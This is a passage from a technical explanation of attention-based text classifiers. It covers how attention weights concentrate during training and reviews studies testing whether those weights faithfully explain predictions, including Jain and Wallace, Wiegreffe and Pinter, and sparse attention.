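LIME approximately recovers the contributions, apart from the constant factor and the correction for the placeholder. If a word has a large attention weight but provides no evidence, its own contribution is zero and the weight has no effect on the score. Lopardo and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a later layer has cancelled what the attention layer emphasized. A word whose contribution equals that of the placeholder also gets a score near zero, even if both contributions are large.

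Their formula for the gradient has two parts. The first describes the effect of changing a word's vector while the attention weights stay fixed, and contains the class vector. The second describes the effect of that change on the attention weights and, like the training formula above, contains the difference between the word's evidence and the score of the whole text. Both parts are multiplied by the word's attention weight, which helps explain why attention weights can correlate with gradient-based scores without showing the direction of a word's effect.

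Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prediction of a sentiment classifier. All the methods they compared gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the product of gradient and input marked it as negative. Only attention ranked "popular" highest. The proofs do not apply directly to an LSTM, because each vector in their model's weighted sum comes from a single word and its position, whereas an LSTM's hidden state also depends on the neighboring words.

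### A separate set of weights for each label

A model can make its attention weights depend on the predicted class by computing a separate set for each class. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues did this in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), where the classes were the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures that hospitals attach to the summary of each patient's stay. The dataset had 8,922 codes, with an average of about 16 per summary. The summaries were about 1,500 words long, and the passage that justifies one code is usually irrelevant to the others.

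Their network, CAML, replaces the LSTM with a convolutional layer, which combines each word with its close neighbors. It has two trained vectors for each code. The first is an attention vector, and a softmax over its dot products with the hidden states gives the attention weights for that code. The second serves as w_c and turns the weighted sum of the hidden states into a score. On average, 71% of CAML's eight most confident predictions per summary were correct, compared with 58% for a convolutional network without attention.

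Mullenbach and colleagues evaluated the explanations by showing a physician short passages for each of 100 predicted codes. One passage for each code came from CAML, selected by its attention weights, and the rest came from three other methods. The physician did not know which method had produced which passage.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML attention | 46 | 22 |
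| Word overlap with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The method in the second row picks the passage most similar to the official description of the code and uses no classifier. It cannot explain how a model reached its prediction, yet the physician liked its passages about as much as CAML's, so plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. CAML's attention also failed in some straightforward cases. For "systolic heart failure", it selected a passage about heart valves that the physician did not find informative, while logistic regression selected one with the words "systolic dysfunction".

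The faithfulness of CAML's weights was still disputed three years later. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) accepts that the weights of a CAML variant give some insight into the model by indicating which parts of the text counted more, but it also describes continuing disagreement about whether such explanations reflect a model's true reasoning.

Separate weights for each label solve only part of the problem. The score for a code still combines attention weights with evidence, and the weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a passage counts for or against the code. The design does not tie a code's attention vector to its evidence vector, so a passage can get a high weight because it counts against the code. The formula for the pressure on attention scores applies to each code separately, so when a code is absent, training raises the scores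 of positions with below-average evidence for that code. A phrase like "no sign of pneumonia" could therefore get a high weight for the pneumonia code, just as "large pneumonia" could. The evaluation does not cover such cases, because the physician saw only codes that CAML had predicted.

The weights from the separate attention layers in the toxic-comment classifier of Risch and colleagues have no sign either.

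A model can also use the labels to compute attention and still produce one set of weights. LEAM, the model that Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Joint Embedding of Words and Labels for Text Classification*, gives every label a vector in the same space as the word vectors. It measures how well each short stretch of text matches each label, keeps only the best match at each position, and applies a softmax to the results. In a sentiment classifier, "dull" might match "negative" and "superb" might match "positive", and both would get high weights. The separate matches show which label each word belongs to, but taking the maximum discards this information.

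Wang and colleagues also applied LEAM to hospital records with 50 possible codes and suggested that its highlighting could reduce the amount doctors have to read. The highlighting may well help a doctor find the medically important words, but a record can have several codes, and the highlighting does not show which code a word supports.

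## Why most of the weight falls on a few words

Most of the weight falls on a few words because training creates differences between the attention scores and softmax exponentiates the scores to produce the weights. The design of an attention layer doesn't require this concentration. Equal scores give equal weights, and a classifier usually starts training with nearly equal scores.

### Small leads become large shares

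If one word's attention score is d points higher than another's, its weight is exp(d) times as large. Each extra point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. When one word leads all the others in a text of n words by the same number of points, its weight is

exp(lead) / (exp(lead) + n − 1)

The effect depends on the length of the text. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) used Amazon reviews averaging 73 words and IMDB film reviews averaging 395. The table gives the leading word's weight in texts of 73, 100 and 395 words.

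| Lead in points | 73 words | 100 words | 395 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | 85% | 80% | 51% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% | 88% |

One word's score can easily exceed the others by this much. The tanh in the score formula keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so a vector v with 100 entries of size 0.1 allows scores from −10 to 10.

Softmax can give large weights to more than one word. If two words in a 100-word text both score 6 points higher than the rest, each gets 45% of the weight. Weights can also stay spread out after training. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that in BERT, a transformer with many separate sets of softmax weights, some sets put at most 10% on any one word. Softmax alone therefore doesn't explain why the weights in LSTM classifiers are concentrated, and most of the explanation lies in training.

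### How training widens a lead

Training raises the attention scores of words with above-average evidence for the correct class. It also moves each hidden state h_i toward the class vector, which increases its evidence. Ignoring side effects on the attention scores, the strength of this push is proportional to β × α_i, where β is again the probability of the wrong class, so positions with more weight gain evidence faster.

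For example, a positive review might have ten words, each with a weight of 0.1. "Superb" has an evidence of 1 for "positive", and the other words have none. The pressure on the attention score of "superb" is β × 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09β, while the pressure on each of the other scores is −0.01β, so the weight of "superb" grows. When it reaches 0.5, the pressure on its score is 0.25β, and its hidden state gets nine times as strong a push as any other. This push increases the word's evidence, which widens the gap to the average evidence and raises the score further. The loop slows down only as the classifier becomes confident and β approaches zero.

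*On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (Lu, Mao and Nayak, 2020) proves that this loop exists in a simplified classifier. Each text contains one topic word, which determines the class, and m other words drawn at random from a much larger vocabulary. The classifier ignores word order and feeds the word vectors straight into the attention layer. All vectors and scores start near zero. Since each topic word occurs far more often than any non-topic word, the proof treats the vectors and scores of the non-topic words as constant.

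Under these assumptions, the attention score s of a topic word and the length of its vector (in suitably scaled units) are tied together throughout training:

length = √(2 (s + (exp(s) − 1) / m))

With 20 other words in the text, the length is about 1.5 when the score is 1 and about 2.8 when it is 3. The formula holds whatever layers follow the attention layer. Lu and colleagues also proved that if the last layer is linear and fixed, with linearly independent class vectors, the classifier ends up attending to the topic word in every text. When they froze either the scores or the word vectors in an experiment on artificial texts, the other grew more slowly than when both learned together, and the classifier's error also fell more slowly.

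The word that gets the most attention early in training can later be overtaken. In sentences from film reviews, "best" occurred in 128 training examples, 103 of them positive, while "powerful" occurred in only 36, all positive. "Best" gained attention first because training adjusted it more often. "Powerful" overtook it later because its examples all pushed in the same direction. Over the course of training, attention shifted from common words weakly linked to the class to rarer words strongly linked to it.

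How concentrated the weights become also depends on whether the last layer is trained. When Lu and colleagues kept it fixed, the larger weight in a sentence containing both words reached roughly 0.8. When they trained it with the rest of the model, both weights stayed below about 0.2. If the last layer cannot adapt, training must rely more on attention to fit the data. The classifier with the fixed layer was also less accurate, at 76.7% compared with 79.6%, so strong concentration does not indicate a better model.

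None of these classifiers contains an LSTM, but *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes a similar sequence in LSTM translation models. The translation models first learned which words correspond to each other from how often the words occur together, and this knowledge then shaped the attention weights.

### What happens in the limit

With unlimited training, the weight can concentrate entirely on one word. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied an attention model with a fixed last layer and a single trained attention vector. They proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, makes this vector grow without limit while its direction settles. In that direction, one selected word per text scores higher than the others by the widest possible margin. Lengthening the vector multiplies the gaps between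 scores, so the selected word's weight tends to 1.

The proof needs several conditions:

- The training loss always falls when the score of the correct class rises, and it changes smoothly.
- Some attention vector puts the selected word ahead of all the others in every training text at once.
- Each selected word has more evidence for the correct class than its closest rivals in attention score.
- Training starts near enough to the final direction, with a large enough vector.

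The third condition compares the selected word only with its closest rivals, so another word in the text may provide more evidence. This could be one reason the word with the largest weight often seemed to provide little evidence in the violation tests of Liu and colleagues.

Real classifiers train the last layer at the same time as the attention. To cover this case, Tarzanagh and colleagues also had to assume that the classes are furthest apart when the selected words get all the weight. Their result describes how the best solutions behave as a limit on the size of the parameters is relaxed. They leave open whether gradient descent reaches those solutions.

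Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, did follow joint training, in an even simpler model with one set of attention scores and one set of vectors, all free to change. With the usual classification loss, all the weight ends up on one position, although equal weights could have produced the same output. This requires both joint training of the scores and vectors and a rule, such as softmax, that makes positions compete for a fixed total. When Varre and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, they did not see the same effect.

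These results describe the limit of endless training, and the weights may approach that limit slowly. Varre and colleagues prove an upper bound on the other weights that shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. Risch and colleagues trained their attention LSTM for just three passes through the data. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect concentration in such a classifier, but it cannot predict how much.

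The concentration of a text's attention weights can be measured by squaring each weight, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. This gives an effective number of words, which is 1 if a single word has all the weight and n if all n words have equal weights. For "you are a fool", with 85% of the weight on "fool", it is about 1.4 out of 4. Tarzanagh and colleagues used this measure on a transformer that classifies images. During 400 passes through the training data, the effective number of image patches fell as the attention parameters grew, as the theory predicts.

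### No reward for a second insult

The document vector is a weighted average, so repeating the evidence does not strengthen it. Suppose a comment contains "idiot", with an evidence of 4 for "toxic", and "stupid", with an evidence of 3. If "idiot" gets all the weight, the class score is 4 (with b_c at zero). If the two words share the weight equally, the score is 3.5. Once the average in this comment exceeds 3, training lowers the attention score of "stupid", even though the word is an insult. "Stupid" regains weight only from comments in which it is the most toxic word. If both insults had an evidence of 4, every division of the weight between them would give the same score, and which one is shaded in a heatmap would depend on chance or an early lead in training.

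Varre and colleagues divided a vocabulary into groups, one for each class, and built every text from the words of a single group, so any word was enough to identify the class. A small transformer with one layer and one set of attention weights could have averaged all the words, but it relied so heavily on individual words that changing one well-chosen word easily reversed its predictions. This weakness faded as they added layers and sets of weights, and the largest weights in each set tended to fall on different words.

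A heatmap with one dark word would have been a fairly faithful explanation of that small transformer, because the model did depend on one word, but it would have hidden the fact that every word in the text pointed to the same class. Serrano and Smith found that removing the sentence with the largest attention weight rarely changed a prediction, and they suspect the same kind of redundancy is the reason. A question about sports, for example, may mention the subject in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

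Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) argue in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* that explaining a comment's removal with only its worst phrase can mislead the person who wrote it, since it implies that the rest was acceptable. They wanted to find every personal attack in a comment, and started from an existing design with two recurrent networks. One network selects words, giving each a weight of exactly 0 or 1, and the other classifies the comment from the selected words alone. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalizes long or fragmented selections.

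Carton and colleagues added a second classifier that receives only the words the selecting network leaves out. Training penalizes the selecting network if this classifier can still detect signs of an attack, which pushes the network to select all the words that indicate one. The gaps themselves could reveal that a comment contained an attack, so they gave half of the comments in each training batch the gaps of another comment.

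They trained on roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments and tested the selections against passages that 40 students highlighted, using the majority view for each word. In the table, precision is the share of selected words that the students highlighted, and recall is the share of highlighted words that the model selected. The last column counts a highlighted passage as found if the model selected any part of it.

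| Model | Precision | Recall | Passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| With "no attack" as the default | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| With the default and the second classifier | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

The second classifier raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58, about the level of an individual student (0.57). It hardly changed the share of passages found, which was already 0.86, so most of the gain must have come from covering more words within passages the model had already found. The students typically highlighted whole phrases, including words that are not offensive by themselves.

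Carton and colleagues were surprised that the original design found so much, because a model that looks for the shortest sufficient selection should stop after one attack. Among the commented test examples with any attack, 29% contained more than one. They tested the version with the default by removing its selected phrases one at a time, which improved the training objective in 65% of cases. The phrases in the other 35% were so important that selecting too much was still the better policy overall. So a classifier that is uncertain about which words it needs may keep redundant ones.

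This is a reason not to assume that attention always drops redundant words, but the two designs differ. Selecting another word here adds a small penalty and takes nothing away from the words already selected. With softmax, a second insult can get weight only if other words lose some. Pluciński and Klimczak's suggestion that one very toxic word uses up the attention therefore remains plausible.

Another remedy is to hide the most influential word and then look for other important words among the rest. *Enhanced Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Models with Progressive Self-supervised Attention Learning* (2021) does this repeatedly during training, then uses the words it finds to guide the training of the attention weights.

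### When nothing in the text is relevant

Because attention weights always sum to one, a heatmap shows some shading even for a harmless comment. Equal weights would also sum to one, so this constraint does not explain why the shading is uneven.

Attention may concentrate on a few words partly because the classifier also needs evidence that a comment is harmless. If the correct class is non-toxic, training raises the attention scores of positions with less evidence for "toxic" than the average. The hidden state at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it, so it may become a reliable sign that the sentence was harmless. This would fit the toxic-comment experiment, in which attention highlighted punctuation marks. Risch and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggested that attention can settle on a few positions because a single hidden state captures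 information from a sequence of words.

The selecting network of Carton and colleagues can leave a comment unmarked because its weights have no fixed total. For this to work, the classifier must predict "no attack" when given no words. Its default probability of an attack was about 0.5, so Carton and colleagues set it to 0.05. As the table shows, this raised precision from 0.38 to 0.48. The words that explain an attack are then those that move the prediction away from "no attack".

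In a related pattern, large language models put much of their attention on the first token of a text. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that excluding this token in LLaMA-8B raises the average entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are, from 1.21 to 2.61.

### When a few words are a fair summary

The pale parts of a heatmap are more reliable than the dark ones, at least for judging how much a position contributes to the class score. Every entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so if w_c has 100 entries of size 0.1, the class evidence at any position lies between −10 and 10. A position with a weight of 0.001 can therefore raise or lower the class score by at most 0.01. The word at that position may still matter, because neighboring hidden states can carry information about it.

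A word with a high attention weight, shaded dark in a heatmap, may provide little evidence for the label, or the wrong evidence for its context. *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (2023) describes how words like "better" and "free" get high weights because they are positive in most training sentences. The model should sometimes ignore such words, especially when a text contrasts two opinions. In these cases, the concentration of weight on a few words is a fault of the classifier, and the heatmap can help expose it.

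If one insult decides a prediction, a heatmap that shades that insult and little else explains the decision well. The same heatmap is inadequate for a user who wants to know everything that must change before the comment can go back online. When many weak signs add up to a prediction, a heatmap concentrated on a few words also misleads people who take the two darkest words for the whole reason.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, argue for short explanations. They measured whether someone who sees only the selected words, without their order, can guess the classifier's prediction. For 200 film reviews, people guessed correctly 89.0% of the time from the five words with the largest weights, and 87.8% of the time from every word with a weight above zero, almost 13 per review.

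This test favors words whose meaning is obvious to people, so it cannot establish that the classifier used them in the expected way. It does suggest that showing more words is not necessarily better.

### Forcing weights to zero

The weights above came from sparsemax, which makes many of them exactly zero, as softmax cannot. Sparsemax replaces the attention scores with the closest set of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Any word whose score is at least one point below the highest gets a weight of zero. In the mixed review "dull plot, superb acting", softmax gave each adjective 0.44. Sparsemax gives each adjective 0.5 and each noun zero, because the nouns' scores are two points lower. An alternative, 1.5-entmax, also produces zeros but usually gives more words a nonzero weight.

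Treviso and Martins trained recurrent classifiers with all three methods and got almost the same accuracy with each. The number of words with a weight above zero varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, sparsemax | Words kept, sparsemax | Words kept, 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 86.2% | 86.3% | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| AG News (news topics) | 96.3% | 96.4% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
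| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.8% | 91.5% | 12.9 | 28.2 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 75.8% | 75.7% | 23.9 | 60.6 |

These counts do not apply to softmax, and they include words with very small weights. Still, "a few words" can mean two or three in a single sentence and two dozen in a longer review, even with a method designed to discard words.

Treviso and Martins consider explanations with exact zeros more faithful by construction, because the attention layer passes on nothing from the positions it discards. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, object that the layer discards hidden states, which are not the same as words. They tested bidirectional LSTMs and transformers on two sets of film reviews and a set of newsgroup posts. Using gradients to measure importance, they found that attention weights agreed better with the importance of hidden states than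 with that of words. On the IMDB reviews, sparser weights agreed even less with word importance.

Meister and colleagues also report that the influence of the input words became more spread out as attention became sparser. This result is doubtful because their correlations between the sparsity setting and the spread of influence are negative, from −0.68 to −0.94 for the LSTMs. They define a higher setting as sparser attention, so negative correlations would mean that influence became less spread out. Their other results do not depend on the sign of these correlations. Influence remained spread over many words in all their settings, and they found no small set of decisive words that sparse attention could identify.

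The two papers measured different things. A person can sometimes guess the prediction from the words that sparse attention selects, even though other words affect it through the hidden states. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance, but their evidence is a good reason not to assume that the classifier ignored a word with zero weight.

Researchers have since applied the idea to large transformers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention of already trained models much sparser without raising their original training loss, and the models then used fewer connections for a given task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) says such training makes attention patterns more interpretable but requires additional fine-tuning. The 2025 paper warns against treating the sparse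 connections as complete explanations of a model's behavior.

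## Tests of whether the weights drive the prediction

In 2019, three papers tested whether the words with the largest attention weights determine the predictions of recurrent text classifiers. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention does not provide meaningful explanations, and Serrano and Smith found it an unreliable guide to importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to half of Jain and Wallace's evidence. The two sides obtained similar numbers where their experiments overlap, and they disagree mainly about what an explanation must do.

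### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this on bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, trained on seven two-class datasets and several tasks that involve a question or a second sentence.

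To check the agreement, they scored every word in two other ways. The gradient score is how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0.37 means that two words picked at random are in the same order in both rankings a little over two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for unrelated rankings.

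They also tested an averaging encoder, a simpler network that has no LSTM and whose hidden states each depend on a single word. The table gives the average τ between attention and the other score, shown as a range where the averages for the two classes differ.

| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
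| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

The values for the averaging encoder are high partly because, with the attention weights fixed, a word can affect the class score only through its own position, so its gradient is its attention weight times another factor. In an LSTM, a word also affects the hidden states of its neighbors, so its gradient depends less directly on its own attention weight.

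A long review contains many unimportant words, and their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary. This could lower τ even if attention correctly identifies the few most important words. Jain and Wallace replied that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet τ between those two measures was on average more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and leave-one-out. They conceded that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top words. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing.

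In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) object to judging one explanation method by its agreement with others, since nobody has shown that the others are right. They compared attention with five newer methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, on a bidirectional LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. On DistilBERT, hardly any of the methods agreed. Even the two versions of SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.11 on IMDB reviews. If established methods disagree this much, a low correlation with them is weak evidence against attention.

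They add that τ can be low for explanations that look alike. In one of their examples, "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average τ between them was 0.01. There may also be no single correct ranking, because even people would struggle to rank every word of a sentence by importance.

The argument is logically sound, since methods can agree and all be wrong, but it is weakest for LSTM text classifiers, the models in dispute. For the LSTM on IMDB, the five other methods had correlations of 0.56 to 0.94 with each other, while attention's correlations with them were only 0.20 to 0.25. Some of the five are closely related, so some agreement between them is expected. LIME is not closely related to the other four, yet its correlations with them were still 0.56 to 0.65. Attention therefore probably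 measures something different from the other methods, although the correlations can't establish which method is faithful.

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition. That would test plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test their other expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights among its positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling made almost no difference to the output even though one word had a large weight.

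Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the weight falls on entirely different words. For a large share of the texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was near this maximum. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its weight on "waste". The search moved the weight to "was", and the probability of "positive" stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so showing people a heatmap of the original weights is misleading.

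A small example shows why it is easy to find different attention weights that give the same score. The invented review "dull plot, superb acting" had a class score of −0.38, with weights of 0.44 on each adjective and 0.06 on each noun. Weights of 0.25 on "dull" and 0.75 on "plot" give the same score, as would many other sets of weights.

Confident predictions leave the search even more room to change the class score, because the limit of 0.01 applies to the probability and not to the score. For example, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, but any score below about −3.9 stays within the limit.

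The diabetes records were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and Jain and Wallace could not find very different weights that preserved it. They suggest that a few words in these records are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight. For records without diabetes, very different weights were again easy to find. The test's outcome therefore depends on how many positions in the text carry usable evidence, as well as on the attention layer.

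### Must an explanation be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter have two objections to this experiment. The first is that it treats the weights as numbers that can be set independently of the rest of the model. The search bypasses the attention layer, which was trained together with the other layers, and finds new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights that combine into a single output, so the search's success is unsurprising. Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

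Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second heatmap does not make the first one false, because attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. They allowed that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but held that the model should then highlight all of them. They also granted that some people may be satisfied with an explanation that is merely sufficient.

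Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what a heatmap is meant to show. If it only shows which hidden states the model weighted heavily, it is true by construction, and weights that the model never used are irrelevant. But most people take a heatmap to mean that the prediction depended on the darkly shaded words, which is false if the model would have given the same answer with its attention on other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement if an explanation must convey how the inputs produce the output. They consider the requirement invalid if an explanation only has to be a plausible account.

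Researchers still take both positions. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review, repeats the requirement that attention be exclusive and consistent with other measures, and it treats the failures to meet this requirement as undermining attention as a causal explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter. Its model predicts which laws apply to a court case, and it uses the attention weights over sentences as explanations. The paper tests these explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the predictions change. This tests whether the predictions depend on those sentences, but it does not require the weights to be unique.

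### Training a rival model

Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the search with a fairer contest. They trained a second LSTM classifier, the rival, to minimize

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where both differences are from the original model. A larger λ rewards the rival more for attending to other words. The rival has to compute all its weights with one attention layer, so it can't use a separate trick for each text. The table shows the results for a λ of 0.001. The last column is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, with its maximum of about 0.69.

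| Dataset | F1, original | F1, rival | Change in probability | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |

On three of the four datasets, the rival model attended to very different words with little or no loss of accuracy. It did clearly worse only on the diabetes records. These results mostly favor Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they object that searching for alternative weights text by text makes the effect look much larger than it is.

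Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, describe the outcome as showing that the weights cannot change much without affecting performance, which does not fit the IMDB and anemia results. They argue more convincingly that a rival trained with a different objective is no longer the standard classifier, so its weights are poor evidence about whether a standard classifier's weights are faithful. More generally, developers can train a classifier to produce misleading attention weights with little loss of accuracy.

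To measure how much attention weights vary when nobody tries to change them, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For records without diabetes, they varied a great deal, so the very different weights that the search had found there look less impressive. This variation is also a problem for heatmaps, because someone who wants to know which words in a record rule out diabetes would get a different answer from each training run, even if every heatmap were faithful to its own model.

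### Does the classifier need its attention layer?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained classifiers whose attention weights were equal throughout training and testing. They argue that if such a classifier does as well as one with learned weights, the attention layer is unnecessary, and asking whether it explains anything is pointless.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
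| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case. This removes 20 Newsgroups, the dataset with the lowest correlations, from the evidence against attention.

An attention layer that a classifier doesn't need may still affect its predictions. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained and tested with equal weights lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on IMDB and 0.5 on Yelp. Classifiers trained with ordinary attention but tested with equal weights lost 6.3 points on each, so their predictions depended on the attention weights even though the task didn't require them. On AG News,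 the losses were only 0.1 and 0.7 points, so the weights made little difference in either test.

A moderator who looks at a heatmap wants to know about the trained model that produced it, so the loss at test time is the more relevant number. That loss is modest but real on film and restaurant reviews. Shuffling the weights at test time gave similar losses, 5.1 points on IMDB and 7.8 on Yelp.

### When there is a question to answer

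Vashishth and colleagues then made the same changes to models for other tasks. In SNLI, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Multi30k is a translation dataset, and the table gives its results as BLEU scores instead of accuracy.

| Attention weights | IMDB | SNLI | Multi30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 90.7 | 75.7 | 31.3 |
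| Equal in training and testing | −0.8 | −41.8 | −10.4 |
| Equal in testing only | −6.3 | −42.9 | −29.4 |
| Shuffled in testing | −5.1 | −41.0 | −29.7 |

"Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" concludes that attention weights are interpretable in tasks like SNLI and translation, but not in the classification of single texts. The paper argues that because a text classifier computes its weights from the text alone, the attention layer works like a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through, and that a gate's settings do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

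This reason is weak because a gate that blocks nearly all of its input limits what the class score can depend on, whatever the layer is called.

The large drop on SNLI also has a simpler cause. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the last layer receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the model has no information about the second sentence, and its accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three answers would achieve. The experiment shows that the prediction depends on the weights, but any model with this structure would give the same result, whether or not a heatmap of the first sentence explained its answers well.

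The correlations that Jain and Wallace report do not follow the proposed division either. The τ between attention and gradients in the LSTM was 0.36 to 0.42 for SNLI, about the same as for most of the classification datasets. It was lower for their question-answering datasets, at 0.17 to 0.30.

Vashishth and colleagues gave annotators 100 IMDB reviews with the original attention weights and 100 with shuffled weights, in mixed order. The annotators judged whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction.

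| Reviews or questions | Top words relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

On bAbI, where the model answers questions about very short stories, the correct answers disappeared along with the sensible heatmaps. On IMDB, most of the correct predictions remained even after the sensible heatmaps were gone. A sensible heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a review classifier's prediction depended on where its weights were. The samples are small, but the gap between 12% and 84% is too wide to be sampling error.

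### Lending the weights to a simpler model

The best evidence in favor of attention comes from a test by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that processes each word without access to its neighbors, and made it combine the words using weights from outside the network in both training and testing. If an LSTM's attention weights mark the important words, they should help the MLP too.

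| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the MLP had a higher F1 score with the original LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. With the rival's weights, it scored lower than with equal weights on SST and IMDB. On the anemia records, it did as well with the rival's weights as with the original ones, perhaps because the rival's weights differed less from the original ones there.

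Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that trained attention weights capture something real about how words relate to classes, and that the rival's weights are not an equally good alternative. Both conclusions seem right, because the results would be hard to explain if the weights were arbitrary.

However, the test measures how useful the attention weights are to another model, not whether the LSTM's own prediction depended on the words with large weights. The LSTM's attention weights can also pass on context that the MLP otherwise lacks.

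The rival models provide evidence against reading the weights as a list of the words used. On IMDB, the rival LSTM had an F1 score of 0.905, while the MLP scored only 0.700 with the same kind of weights. The hidden states at the heavily weighted positions were a good basis for a prediction even though the words there were not, presumably because the hidden states carried information from the rest of the review. Ordinary training has no reason to push the weights so far from the useful words, but the example shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee that the weights will stay close to them.

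### Erasing the largest weights

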